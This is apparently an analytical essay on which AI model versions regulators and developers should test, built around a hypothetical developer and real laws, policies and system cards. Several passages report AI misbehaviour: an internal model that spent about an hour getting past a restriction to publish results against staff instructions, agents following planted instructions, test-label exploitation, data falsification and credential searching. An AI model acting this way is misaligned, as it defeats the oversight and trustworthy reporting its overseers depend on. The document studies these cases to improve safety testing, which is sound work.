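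The Commission expects a modification of this size to change systemic risk significantly, and the effect of the training does not depend on which company does it. If Larkfield modifies its own model that heavily, it should therefore expect the old results to be a poor guide to the new variant, even though the Commission treats both as one model.

Compute can also be a poor measure of how much a change matters. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of the compute originally used to train it. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could in principle treat a dangerous modification that uses little compute as significant. In the Commission's view, few modifications reached the threshold in 2025, and the test is mainly meant for the future.

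#### Does the definition close gaps or hide differences?

Under the lineage rule, Larkfield can't avoid its duties by renaming a variant, compressing it, or splitting later training into small steps. The rule also allows duties to start before there is a snapshot to test. A provider planning a training run should estimate its compute beforehand, and if it expects to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, it must notify the Commission within two weeks.

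Distillation remains a difficult case. If Larkfield trains a small model from scratch and then trains it further on LK-04's answers, the small model has had its own pre-training run, which suggests that it is a new model. But paragraph 23 lists distillation as one way a provider develops an existing model.

The definition can also hide differences between variants. Larkfield could test LK-04 chat, find that it refuses nearly all dangerous requests, and report this as a fact about "the model". A helpful-only variant, which belongs to the same model under paragraph 23, would refuse almost none of them. Both results could be correct, but a reader who saw only the first would have no reason to suspect the second.

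The guidelines require the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk continuously throughout the model's lifecycle. The provider may combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. This makes Larkfield responsible for all 40 variants but doesn't specify which ones to test. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds detail, including lighter treatment of sufficiently similar models. The broad definition seems to work well for assigning responsibility but badly for labelling evidence. Larkfield could fix much of the labelling problem by naming the snapshot and system behind every result.

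#### Variants that never reach the market

The AI Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, so the broad definition is less broad than it looks. Whether it covers an internal variant depends on the variant's relatives and its use:

- *A research agent from a released lineage.* LK-11 shares its base model with LK-04, which Larkfield sells. Paragraph 23 treats them as the same model "throughout its development, market availability, and use", so the duties should extend to LK-11 even though no customer can reach it.
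- *Internal use before the first release.* Larkfield's staff used LK-04 as a coding agent from 20 July, more than six weeks before the public launch. The Act excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Larkfield could argue that this covers its coding agent. A regulator could reply that 300 people doing ordinary work with the agent is not prototyping, and that the lifecycle had already begun.
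- *A lineage that Larkfield never sells.* Suppose Larkfield trains a second base model and uses it only in-house. Under paragraph 53, this can still count as placing the model on the market if the internal processes are essential to a product or service for others, or affect people's rights in the EU. A model that filters every chat for customers would probably qualify. One that only designs experiments for the next generation of models probably wouldn't.

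The last case is the most serious gap, because a model that does research may be more capable and have wider permissions than any model on sale. The EU's treatment of a model like Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 could depend on whether it shares a base model with a released one, which outsiders may be unable to find out. The Commission says that market placement needs to be assessed case by case, so a regulator might still interpret it more broadly.

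### California and New York

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. The law has one rule for deploying models and others for using them internally.

Under the deployment rule, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or, in the words of the California Legislature's bill analysis, "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The unit is a version of a model, which is narrower than the lineage the EU uses, so a company could have to publish again for a variant that the Commission would consider the same model.

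The rules on internal use in the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) cover more. The law defines catastrophic risk to include risk from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, and large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) writes that the framework must address how the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025).

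Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and then replaced its text with a version closer to California's law. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

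The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains at least three units of assessment:

| Provision | Wording or rule | Unit in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Close to a lineage |
| Public transparency report | Before or when deploying "a substantially modified version" | A version available to third parties |
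| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state office accepts | All the developer's frontier models together |
| Disclosure statement | Identifies the company, its owners and its contacts | Developer |

Under the New York law, a company deploys a frontier model when it lets outsiders use, change or copy the model, or build it into their own software. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. A limited release to selected partners could therefore count as deployment, but giving the model to outside testers or the company's own staff would not.

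If Larkfield is large enough, it must publish a report on LK-04 but not on the three research agents. The agents should appear in the confidential summaries if Larkfield has assessed their risks. The word "any" leaves some doubt, since a company could summarise only the assessments it chose to make. But the law also requires a framework that describes how the company assesses risk from internal use, and a company that ignores its framework can be fined. The register would help here as well, because the required disclosure statement names the company and its owners but need not list its models.

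The New York law does not define "substantially modified." Each large developer must instead explain in its framework how it decides when a change is large enough to require a new report. This flexibility is probably wise given how quickly training methods change, but it allows companies to set very different standards. Larkfield might use extra compute as its criterion, while a competitor might use a drop in safety scores.

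The phrase also leaves open what a developer should compare the new version with. The last version with a published report would be a better choice than the previous checkpoint, because many small changes can add up.

The penalties make the developer's chosen definition enforceable, at least in theory. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. "Large developers" have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for a first violation is under 0.2% of that revenue. Penalizing companies for not following their frameworks also gives them a reason to write vague definitions that are hard to violate.

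### Anthropic's scope rule

Some company policies are more specific about internal models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the fifth version in less than five months, so citations need a version number.

Under this version, each of Anthropic's periodic risk reports covers every model publicly deployed on the coverage date. It also covers an internally deployed model if Anthropic has determined by publication that the model could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research, and that these risks significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes internal models Anthropic is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

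The policy sensibly combines assessments of models with an assessment of the developer. Its scope rule selects models, partly by how the company uses them. For each model in scope, the report must give evidence about capabilities and behaviour and describe the safeguards. The developer-level assessment covers the overall risk from Anthropic's models and actions. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together where it can justify the grouping.

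Larkfield's LK-04 would be in scope because the public can use it. It is less clear whether the three research agents would be. LK-11 can launch training runs, but 25 researchers direct its work. Larkfield could say that the research isn't fully autonomous if the researchers approve each run, or that it isn't large-scale if the agent runs only a few experiments. The agents would then be in scope only if Larkfield judged them significantly riskier than its earlier models. A report could therefore cover four of the 40 variants, or only LK-04.

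The rule is also somewhat circular, because Anthropic has to estimate an internal model's risk before it knows whether the model needs a full assessment. The rule doesn't prescribe a test for this first estimate, so much depends on the company's judgement and on whether its staff notice every model in use. A short screening test for every entry in the register would make the rule more reliable.

For internal models, the rule covers only misalignment and automated research. A helpful-only variant that gave employees dangerous help with biology would not come into scope for that reason alone. The policy discusses malicious insiders in its recommendations for the whole industry once AI can automate research. Larkfield might do better to include misuse by staff in its scope rule from the start, because its helpful-only variants already exist.

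Despite these weaknesses, the rule covers models that a release-based system would miss. The August 2026 report that revealed Model 2 came out under this version, whose main advantage over the phrase "use it extensively internally" is that it names one kind of use that always counts.

### The base model as a yardstick

A regulator might avoid counting variants by measuring only the base model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed something like this on 22 November 2026. He wants AI companies to agree on limits to development, with perplexity as a shared measure, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

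Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers often report its logarithm, called the loss. Lower is better for both. OpenAI measures the loss on internal code it keeps out of training.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when their loss reached about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, they correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

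OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed on 30 November with an essay calling for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each limit, and the limits could loosen as confidence in safety grows (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

A perplexity limit would apply to a whole lineage. All 40 of Larkfield's variants would share one score, because developers measure perplexity before the later stages of training. The company could calculate the score early and with little compute. The limit would apply whether or not Larkfield planned to release anything, which would close the EU's gap for lineages that stay in-house.

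Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss figures and several objections. Each company measures the loss on its own code, so the scales aren't comparable. A company with more repetitive code could get a lower loss from an equally good model. A shared test text would help, but someone would have to keep it secret so that developers couldn't train on it. The Rupture Brief points out that neither of OpenAI's essays proposes an outside body to check the scores. Kaplan's post raises the idea of evaluators who work inside the companies.

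Kaplan's other objection concerns the choice of unit. By Anthropic's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference in scores comes from training done after the base model. Any limit on loss would have treated these two models alike, although one was much more capable.

He also argues that a cap on pre-training alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's post warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". His prediction is harder to test than the comparison of GPT-4o and o1. It seems plausible, because companies that can't improve the base model will look for gains elsewhere, but it depends on whether the cap is the only limit. A rule could combine the cap with tests of the variants that companies build from their base models.

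Larkfield and its regulator could then use perplexity to tell when a new lineage deserves more attention, but not whether LK-11 is more dangerous than LK-04, since both would have the same score.

### Regulating developers instead of models

If models are so hard to separate, a regulator could put the main duty on the company that makes them. It would decide which developers to cover, for instance by revenue or research spending, and require each to show that it keeps the risk from all its AI work acceptably low.

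This would prevent many disputes about definitions. Larkfield and its regulator wouldn't need to agree on whether LK-11 is a new model, a substantial modification or a late stage of an old one. The duty would also cover things that aren't properties of any model, such as the security of the weights, the permissions staff give to agents, and whether anybody reads the monitoring logs. It would apply whether or not a model is released, so the company couldn't avoid the duty by keeping its best lineage in-house.

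Anthropic supports a version of this idea. In its policy, it suggests that third parties should decide which developers have to provide risk analyses and whether their arguments for safety are adequate. One analysis could cover a broad category of models, so developers wouldn't need a new one for each release, and smaller companies would avoid unnecessary work. Anthropic would itself be regulated and could benefit from writing fewer reports, so its support is not strong evidence that the approach is safe. However, the argument based on the difficulty of separating models doesn't depend on Anthropic's support.

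A threshold based on company size can miss dangerous models. Under the New York State Senate's text, a start-up with little revenue could train a model above 10²⁶ operations and not count as a large developer. It would have to publish basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses, but not a risk framework or a summary of risk assessments. Small companies that modify powerful open models could also fall below a size threshold. New York partly addresses this by considering both the model's compute and the company's revenue. A regulator could lower the revenue threshold for companies that train especially capable models.

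Critics can also object that judging the company repeats the problem with paragraph 23 on a larger scale. A report that rates Larkfield's overall risk as low may omit the one research agent whose permissions nobody has reviewed. This is a good reason to require the company's report to include evidence about particular models, as Anthropic's policy does. The objection is weaker as a case against duties on developers, because a regulator that tests only named models can miss the same agent.

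The hardest objection to answer is that a claim that a company manages risk well is difficult to verify. An outsider with the right model file can repeat a test and show that the developer's score was wrong, but evidence about risk management comes mostly from the company's own records and explanations, and reasonable experts may disagree about what counts as adequate. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. METR's assessment of four companies shows that outside evaluators can work with access to internal models and staff. Such access can reduce the problem but can't eliminate it while companies control what evaluators see.

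For these reasons, it seems best to hold the developer responsible, but to have it make safety claims about deployments and support them with tests of identified snapshots and systems. Larkfield would write one report containing five safety cases instead of 240. The public chat product, the staff coding agent and each of the three research agents would have separate cases because they differ in users, permissions or weights. Larkfield could group the other 36 variants if it explains what the members of each group share and why none is likely to be much riskier than the one it tests.

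## Choosing which versions to test

The assessor has to choose which versions to test for Larkfield's five safety cases and its groups of similar variants. Developers usually test the version they are about to release, but the assessor could pick at least four other kinds of version from the register.

### Matching versions to risks

| Version | Risk it suits | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
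| Release candidate | Misuse by customers, bad behaviour in the product | Stronger variants that stay inside the company |
| Most capable internal variant | Theft of the weights, automated research | Faults in the weaker version that most people use |
| Helpful-only variant | Dangerous abilities that refusals would hide | Whether the product refuses |
| Variant with the widest permissions | Accidents and sabotage by agents | Abilities that its usual work doesn't need |
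| Random sample | Faults that many variants share | Faults in only one or two variants |

The release candidate is often not a company's strongest model. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it published a chart in which the model trailed the restricted Mythos Preview. Anthropic also wrote that Mythos Preview was still its best-aligned model, according to the company's own evaluations. Testing only Opus 4.7 would therefore have understated what Anthropic's strongest model could do, and might have overstated how often that model misbehaved.

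A developer can use such a ranking to save work, since weaker models may need fewer tests if the strongest has been tested thoroughly. In May, Anthropic concluded that its next model, Claude Opus 4.8, was no more capable than Mythos Preview and that the risk of catastrophe from releasing it remained low with existing safeguards. But the ranking has to hold for each dangerous ability separately. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol together in November and gave them the same risk ratings for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry. Only Astra reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

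The strongest version on sale sometimes has no safety tests of its own. The forum post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* makes this complaint about GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released alongside GPT-5.4 Thinking on 5 March 2026. Its authors thought Pro was probably the best model in the world for several dangerous kinds of work, including biological research and running cyberattacks. Only Thinking had a system card, and they knew of no safety tests of Pro. OpenAI had explained a similar omission with GPT-5 by saying that the Pro version was the Thinking model with extra computation running in parallel, so it treated the existing results as strong proxies. That argument is reasonable for how often a model refuses, but weaker for capability, because customers pay for the extra computation to get better results. An assessor who wants to know the most that customers could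 do should test the model with the largest computation budget they can buy.

### Capability ceilings and behaviour estimates

For a capability test, the assessor should choose the strongest weights, supply good tools and a large budget, and remove filters and refusals, since refusals would hide abilities. A behaviour test needs the same weights, prompts, filters and permissions as the version people actually use, including its refusals, which are part of the behaviour being measured.

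In its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured safe behaviour at the lowest reasoning settings, because those account for the vast majority of use, and measured capability at maximum effort.

Testing only at the lowest effort setting can mislead if a small share of use causes most of the harm. Suppose 95% of LK-04's sessions use low effort and go wrong 0.1% of the time, while the other 5% are long agentic jobs that go wrong 2% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.2%. A test at low effort would give about half that rate and miss the long jobs, which cause just over half of the failures. Larkfield should test each kind of use and weight the results by its share of sessions.

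#### Refusals in capability tests

Refusals can determine whether a capability score falls above or below a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example from a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge that rarely appears in print. Experts scored 80%, which OpenAI uses as a warning threshold. The model scored 63%, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal or evasive answer as correct.

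Those figures correspond to 38 right answers and 16 refusals. OpenAI's adjustment gives an upper bound, because the model would probably have got some of the 16 wrong. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, instead leaves out refused questions. Its method would give a score of 38 out of 44, or 86%, but assumes that the refused questions were no harder than the others. Both methods put the model above the threshold.

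A helpful-only version removes most of this guesswork, and OpenAI used one for its tests of more advanced biology. The release version scored higher on a test of predicting how mutations change a human protein (0.40 versus 0.35), while the helpful-only version scored higher on a test about how coronaviruses enter cells (0.45 versus 0.42). The differences could be noise, or the extra training could have reduced the helpful-only version's ability. All four scores were well below OpenAI's thresholds of 0.60 and 0.75, so the choice of version made no difference here. It could matter when scores are closer to a threshold, which is a good reason to test both versions and use the higher score.

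Helpful-only and fully trained versions can also support different safety claims. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested whether the model could run a covert political influence campaign by itself. The helpful-only version fell well short of the necessary ability, and the fully trained version refused. If somebody stole the weights and trained away the refusals, only the first result would still be reassuring.

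#### The product as people use it

Estimates of a model's behaviour are sensitive to instructions that a developer can change quickly. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated office software, on tasks that made it easy to leak data or buy something without permission. Without special instructions, Sol caused an unwanted outcome in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. With a policy that told the models when to ask the user first, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%. Sol's rate was therefore more than five times Astra's without the policy, but less than three times Astra's with it. The comparison with the policy describes the product, since users get the policy by default, while the one without it is more relevant to a customer who might leave the policy out.

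An assessor also needs to know which layer of protection produced a good result. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing one checkpoint with several sets of safeguards. With the production safeguards on, the model refused every request in a test about evading the checks on DNA orders. With the outer filters off, an early variant rarely refused. The product would have passed an ordinary behaviour test while relying almost entirely on one layer. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the outer filters.

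Anthropic sells some models in two forms. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card for those models, the two are the same model, except that Fable has extra classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. One capability test can serve both products, but each needs its own estimate of how often it gives dangerous help. For the previous generation, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons, which testing only the filtered product would not have revealed.

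### Random samples miss rare variants

An assessor who doesn't know which variants are dangerous could test a few at random, but will probably miss the dangerous ones if they are rare.

Suppose 2 of Larkfield's 40 variants are dangerous and the assessor tests 5 at random. The first dangerous variant has a 35/40 chance of going untested. If it does, the second has a 34/39 chance of going untested too. The chance of missing both is (35/40) × (34/39), or about 76%.

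| Variants tested | Chance of missing both |
|---|---|
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 56% |
| 20 | 24% |
| 30 | 5.8% |
| 31 | 4.6% |

The assessor would have to test 31 of the 40 variants to bring the chance of missing both dangerous ones below 5%, and would still find both only 60% of the time. The table also assumes that the test always detects a dangerous variant. If it detects one only 80% of the time, the chance of missing both after 31 tests is about 14%.

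Testing randomly chosen variants is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If 10 of the 40 variants share a fault, a random sample of 10 will include at least one of them more than 96% of the time. Even a small sample should find a weakness from the base model, because it may appear throughout the lineage, but could miss one from a single team's fine-tuning, which may exist in only one variant.

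The register can help the assessor do better than chance. Suppose the assessor picks the ten variants with the most additional training or the widest permissions, and that group includes both dangerous ones. Testing five of the ten at random would miss both only 22% of the time. But if both are outside the group, those five tests will miss them, so the assessor should reserve a few random tests for the other variants.

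A short screening test for every variant may be the best use of time. If a screen takes two hours, Larkfield can run it on all 40 variants in two working weeks. If the screen catches each dangerous variant 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 4% chance of missing both dangerous variants. That is slightly lower than the chance of missing both after 31 weeks of perfect full tests on a random sample. But the errors may well not be independent, because two variants with the same unusual ability could both pass a screen that doesn't test for it.

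### The best of twenty

Developers sometimes test many variants and report the highest score, which tends to be too high even if every test is sound. Suppose 20 variants each have a true score of 50%, and each answers its own random set of 400 questions. The standard error of each score, the typical size of a chance error, is then 2.5 percentage points.

A normally distributed error has probability Φ(z) of being below z standard errors. The chance that all 20 errors are below z is Φ(z)²⁰, which equals one half when z is about 1.8. So the highest score is at least 1.8 standard errors too high in half of such comparisons, and about 1.9 standard errors, or 4.7 points, too high on average. Larkfield should expect to report a top score of 54.7% for a group of variants that would all score 50% in the long run.

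When equally good versions are tested, the highest score overstates that version's true performance by an average of 1.2 standard errors with 5 versions and 2.2 with 40. The excess is smaller if the versions really differ, because the best one then usually gets the highest score. It is also smaller if they all answer the same questions, since an easy set raises every score together.

For a dangerous ability, this error is on the side of caution. If Larkfield adds safeguards whenever a score reaches 53%, a lucky 54.7% would make it add unnecessary safeguards, which costs money but doesn't put anybody at risk. Taking the highest score doesn't correct for a weak test, though. A poor prompt or a small budget lowers all 20 scores, so even the highest may be too low.

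When Larkfield releases the variant that looks safest in testing, the test results tend to make that variant look safer than it is. Suppose 20 candidates all misbehave in 2% of cases, and Larkfield tests each one 2,000 times and releases the one with the lowest measured rate. It can expect to report a rate of about 1.4%, but its customers will experience 2%. Choosing the variant with the highest refusal rate or honesty score inflates that result in the same way. An inflated capability score can also mislead Larkfield later if it uses that variant as its reference model. A new variant that is slightly more capable than the reference may then appear less capable, and so seem to need less testing.

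Choosing the highest score can also favour a variant that has found a flaw in the test. OpenAI discovered that some interim checkpoints of GPT-6 Astra had used a label staff left in the test environment to work out how many correct answers each problem in a protein test had. This was one reason OpenAI retired the test.

To avoid these problems, Larkfield should use the first round only to choose a variant. It should then test that variant on new questions and report the second result. Repeating the old questions would remove the luck of a particular run, but would keep any advantage from questions that happened to suit the variant. New questions are just as important after a repair. SecureBio's finding that the updated GPT-6.2 variant refused every request is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the reported weakness, but weaker evidence that the variant would refuse similar requests in other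 tests.

If Larkfield's team has seven weeks, it could spend two on the screen and five on fuller tests. Capability and behaviour tests need different variants, so the team can divide the five weeks into ten half-week slots. Three could go to capability tests of a helpful-only variant, LK-11 and the strongest remaining variant from the screen. Seven could go to behaviour tests, five of them for the systems with their own safety cases and two for variants drawn at random from the other 36.

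### What recent system cards describe

System cards increasingly state which version produced a result, but the version often differs from test to test. As Abraham and Bucknall noted, some scores in Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7 are the highest across several snapshots. Reporting the highest score reduces the risk of understating a dangerous ability, but it can also make the final model look better at useful tasks than it is. To judge the size of the effect, readers would need to know how many snapshots Anthropic compared and what the final one scored.

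OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra also combines results from several versions. On one protein test, the release version scored higher than the helpful-only version. The table shows only the higher score, but the text gives both. Giving both is better than publishing only the maximum, because readers can see that the choice of version didn't affect the conclusion.

Outside testers received still other versions of GPT-6 Astra:

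- SecureBio had a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards. Its record score of 57.8% on a virology test came from the first. The second reproduced published biological AI models at 83% of their original performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, tested a "near-final, representative version" for three days, with high-volume access on two of them.
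- Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, used a checkpoint with safeguards on. It estimated that hidden instructions in files and web pages would succeed at least once in 15 attempts in 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A headline that combined these results would not describe any single system. It could pair a helpful-only variant's abilities with a protected variant's resistance to attack. Each choice of version was legitimate for its own test, since the testers were asking different questions.

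Short access limits what outsiders can conclude. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its short assessment of GPT-6 Astra were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the two highest reasoning settings Apollo reported, Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in 41% and 51% of samples.

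In an earlier assessment, SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. It ran its benchmarks on the later one, and three biologists spent about 22 hours in total talking to both. OpenAI had turned off the biological content filters. This helped SecureBio measure capability, but it could not fairly compare refusals with those of GPT-5.4, which had been tested with the filters on.

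Testing an early version gives the developer time to fix what the testers find. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio got access on 26 October and sent its first findings four days later. It received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. This sequence seems better than a single early or late test. An early test alone would have described a fault that OpenAI later repaired, and a first test in the final week might have left no time to repair it.

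Developers are also beginning to describe the versions their own staff use. Both the GPT-6 Astra card and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) have a section on internal deployment. OpenAI also compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation up to a certain point, let each model continue from there in a simulated workspace, and used a monitor to flag bad behaviour. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73. But Astra received more flags for searching for credentials, so a total can fall while one kind of bad behaviour becomes more common. Because the tasks came from staff, this test is a better guide to internal risk than an ordinary chat test, but OpenAI warns that it measures behaviour among customers less directly.

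### Research agents and teams of agents

Testing a specialised agent as a plain chatbot can miss most of what it can do. LK-11 can edit experiments and launch training runs, and its jobs may last for days. The assessor should test it with the tools it uses for this work, on jobs that long, and with as many copies as Larkfield normally runs together.

The length of the run alone can change the result. In one assessment, OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in a widely used web browser. The model could direct up to 64 subagents, which are further copies that work on parts of a task. It first succeeded after 29 hours, against a build that lacked some of the browser's normal protections, and needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. A test with a 24-hour limit would have ended in failure. Experts supervised the work without offering ideas, so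 the result is a fair measure of what the system could do alone. Without a single-agent run for comparison, it doesn't show how much the subagents contributed.

Anthropic reported that on a test of finding obscure facts online, a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent scored 83.73% and a team scored 86.57%. Anthropic published these corrected figures after finding more cases in which the model had reached answers in unintended ways. The gain is small, perhaps because one agent already did well. Teams could help more on work that divides easily, such as trying many experiments at once.

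More copies also mean more chances for something to go wrong. If an agent takes a harmful action in 1 of 1,000 runs, at least one agent in a team of 64 independent copies will do so about 6% of the time. Real copies are not independent, because they share weights and can pass messages to each other. A mistake could spread through the team, or one copy might catch another's error. The assessor can only learn which happens more often by testing the team.

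OpenAI has begun to test how agents respond to messages from other agents. In one setup, an agent doing an ordinary browsing task could find a message board with instructions to misbehave. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. These tests do not cover messages between agents that work for the same user in the same scaffold, although OpenAI had noticed such communication internally. Larkfield's research agents would probably communicate this way.

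Some agents also change themselves between tests. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, review systems that revise their own prompts, memory, tools and working methods. In one experiment they describe, researchers planted misleading tasks in the benchmark that an agent used to improve itself. The agent added an insecure instruction to its own setup. Its successors inherited the instruction and kept producing insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. A hash of the weights would not reveal this kind of change. If an agent keeps notes or edits its own instructions, the assessor should freeze and test a copy of the whole system, including its current memory, because a freshly installed copy may behave differently.

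### OpenAI's long-running model

A company's tests can miss some of a model's behavior when they don't match the work the model does. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes this happening with a general-purpose internal model that could work alone for very long periods. In May, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. A limited group of staff then used the model under monitoring, and it behaved in ways the company's existing tests had not captured.

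This model often kept trying to get past a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user. In one case it published its results on a public site. Staff had told it to share them only inside the company, but the instructions for the benchmark it was working on called for public submissions. The model took about an hour to get past the restriction that should have prevented this, and a short test could easily have ended before then. In other cases each step looked acceptable by itself and the problem was clear only from the whole sequence, but OpenAI's usual controls judged individual actions.

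The company paused access and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It also trained the model to retain instructions better during long runs, since losing them had been part of the problem. A new monitor tracked each job from start to finish and could pause it and alert the user. Users also got better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the jobs that had gone wrong, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no further serious evasion of its safeguards.

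The replay is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well the new safeguards work, because OpenAI designed them after studying failures like these. The account doesn't include the number of replays or the catch rate, and OpenAI notes that a replayed job may not go wrong in the same way again. The weeks of later use are better evidence because they included new tasks, but they are still limited evidence about rare failures, since few people had access and OpenAI relied partly on the new monitor to notice problems.

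The case also gives a reason to limit a new agent's first users and permissions even if it passes its tests. OpenAI did a version of this with GPT-6 Astra. The model had to pass alignment tests before any internal use, and most staff could use it as a coding agent only after a period of restricted access. Larkfield gave LK-11 to 25 researchers after a 24-hour check and allowed the agent to launch training runs. If LK-11's jobs normally last a week, Larkfield should first run several week-long jobs in an isolated copy of its research environment, and then let two or three researchers use the agent with a person approving each training run.

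## Deciding whether earlier results still apply

After seven weeks of testing, Larkfield has good evidence about a few of its versions. Its engineers then propose two more. LK-41 is a compressed copy of LK-04 that would make the public chat product cheaper to run. LK-42 is the research agent LK-11 after another round of reinforcement learning on Larkfield's experiments. Its users want it to launch training runs without a person approving each one.

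Testing both from scratch would take another two weeks, and by then the engineers would have more versions ready to test. Larkfield could instead argue, for each version, that the earlier results still apply. A developer that tests one checkpoint and ships another relies on such an argument, even if nobody writes it down.

### Building the argument

A written version has five steps:

1. Name the reference model by its hash and list the conclusions that its tests support.
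2. List every difference between the old system and the new one, including training, scaffold, prompts, filters, permissions and users.
3. Note which earlier conclusions each difference could affect.
4. Run light tests of those conclusions.
5. Repeat the full tests only where real doubt remains.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives the reasoning behind the last step. A safety claim usually rests on a series of inferences, such as from the test questions to similar questions, from the bare model to a product, and from this month's build to next month's. After an update, only the inferences whose subject, conditions or assumptions have changed need to be rechecked. To find them, Reynolds describes both ends of each inference by the thing tested, the cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period, and then compares the two descriptions. Any of these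 can differ even when both ends share a product name.

The paper's argument is conceptual and its main example is an invented law firm, so it doesn't show how many mistakes the procedure would prevent in practice. It does explain why asking whether "the model" has changed is too crude. LK-42 has changed in ways that matter for some conclusions and not for others:

| Difference from LK-11 | Earlier conclusion at risk | Light test and result | Decision |
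|---|---|---|---|
| More reinforcement learning | Can't replace Larkfield's researchers | Short research benchmark: clear rise | Repeat the full capability test |
| More reinforcement learning | Gives little help with biological weapons | Short biology benchmark on a helpful-only copy: no rise | Carry over |
| More reinforcement learning | Reports failed experiments honestly | 200 experiments with planted faults: unclear | Repeat the full behaviour test |
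| No human approval of training runs | A single mistake does limited harm | No test of the model can settle this | Write a new safety case |

LK-41 needs less work because only its weights have changed. Compression rarely adds abilities, so the finding that LK-04 lacks a dangerous ability should carry over after a short check. But compression could weaken the model's refusals, so Larkfield should replay its 400 stored requests and read any that the new version answers but the old one refused.

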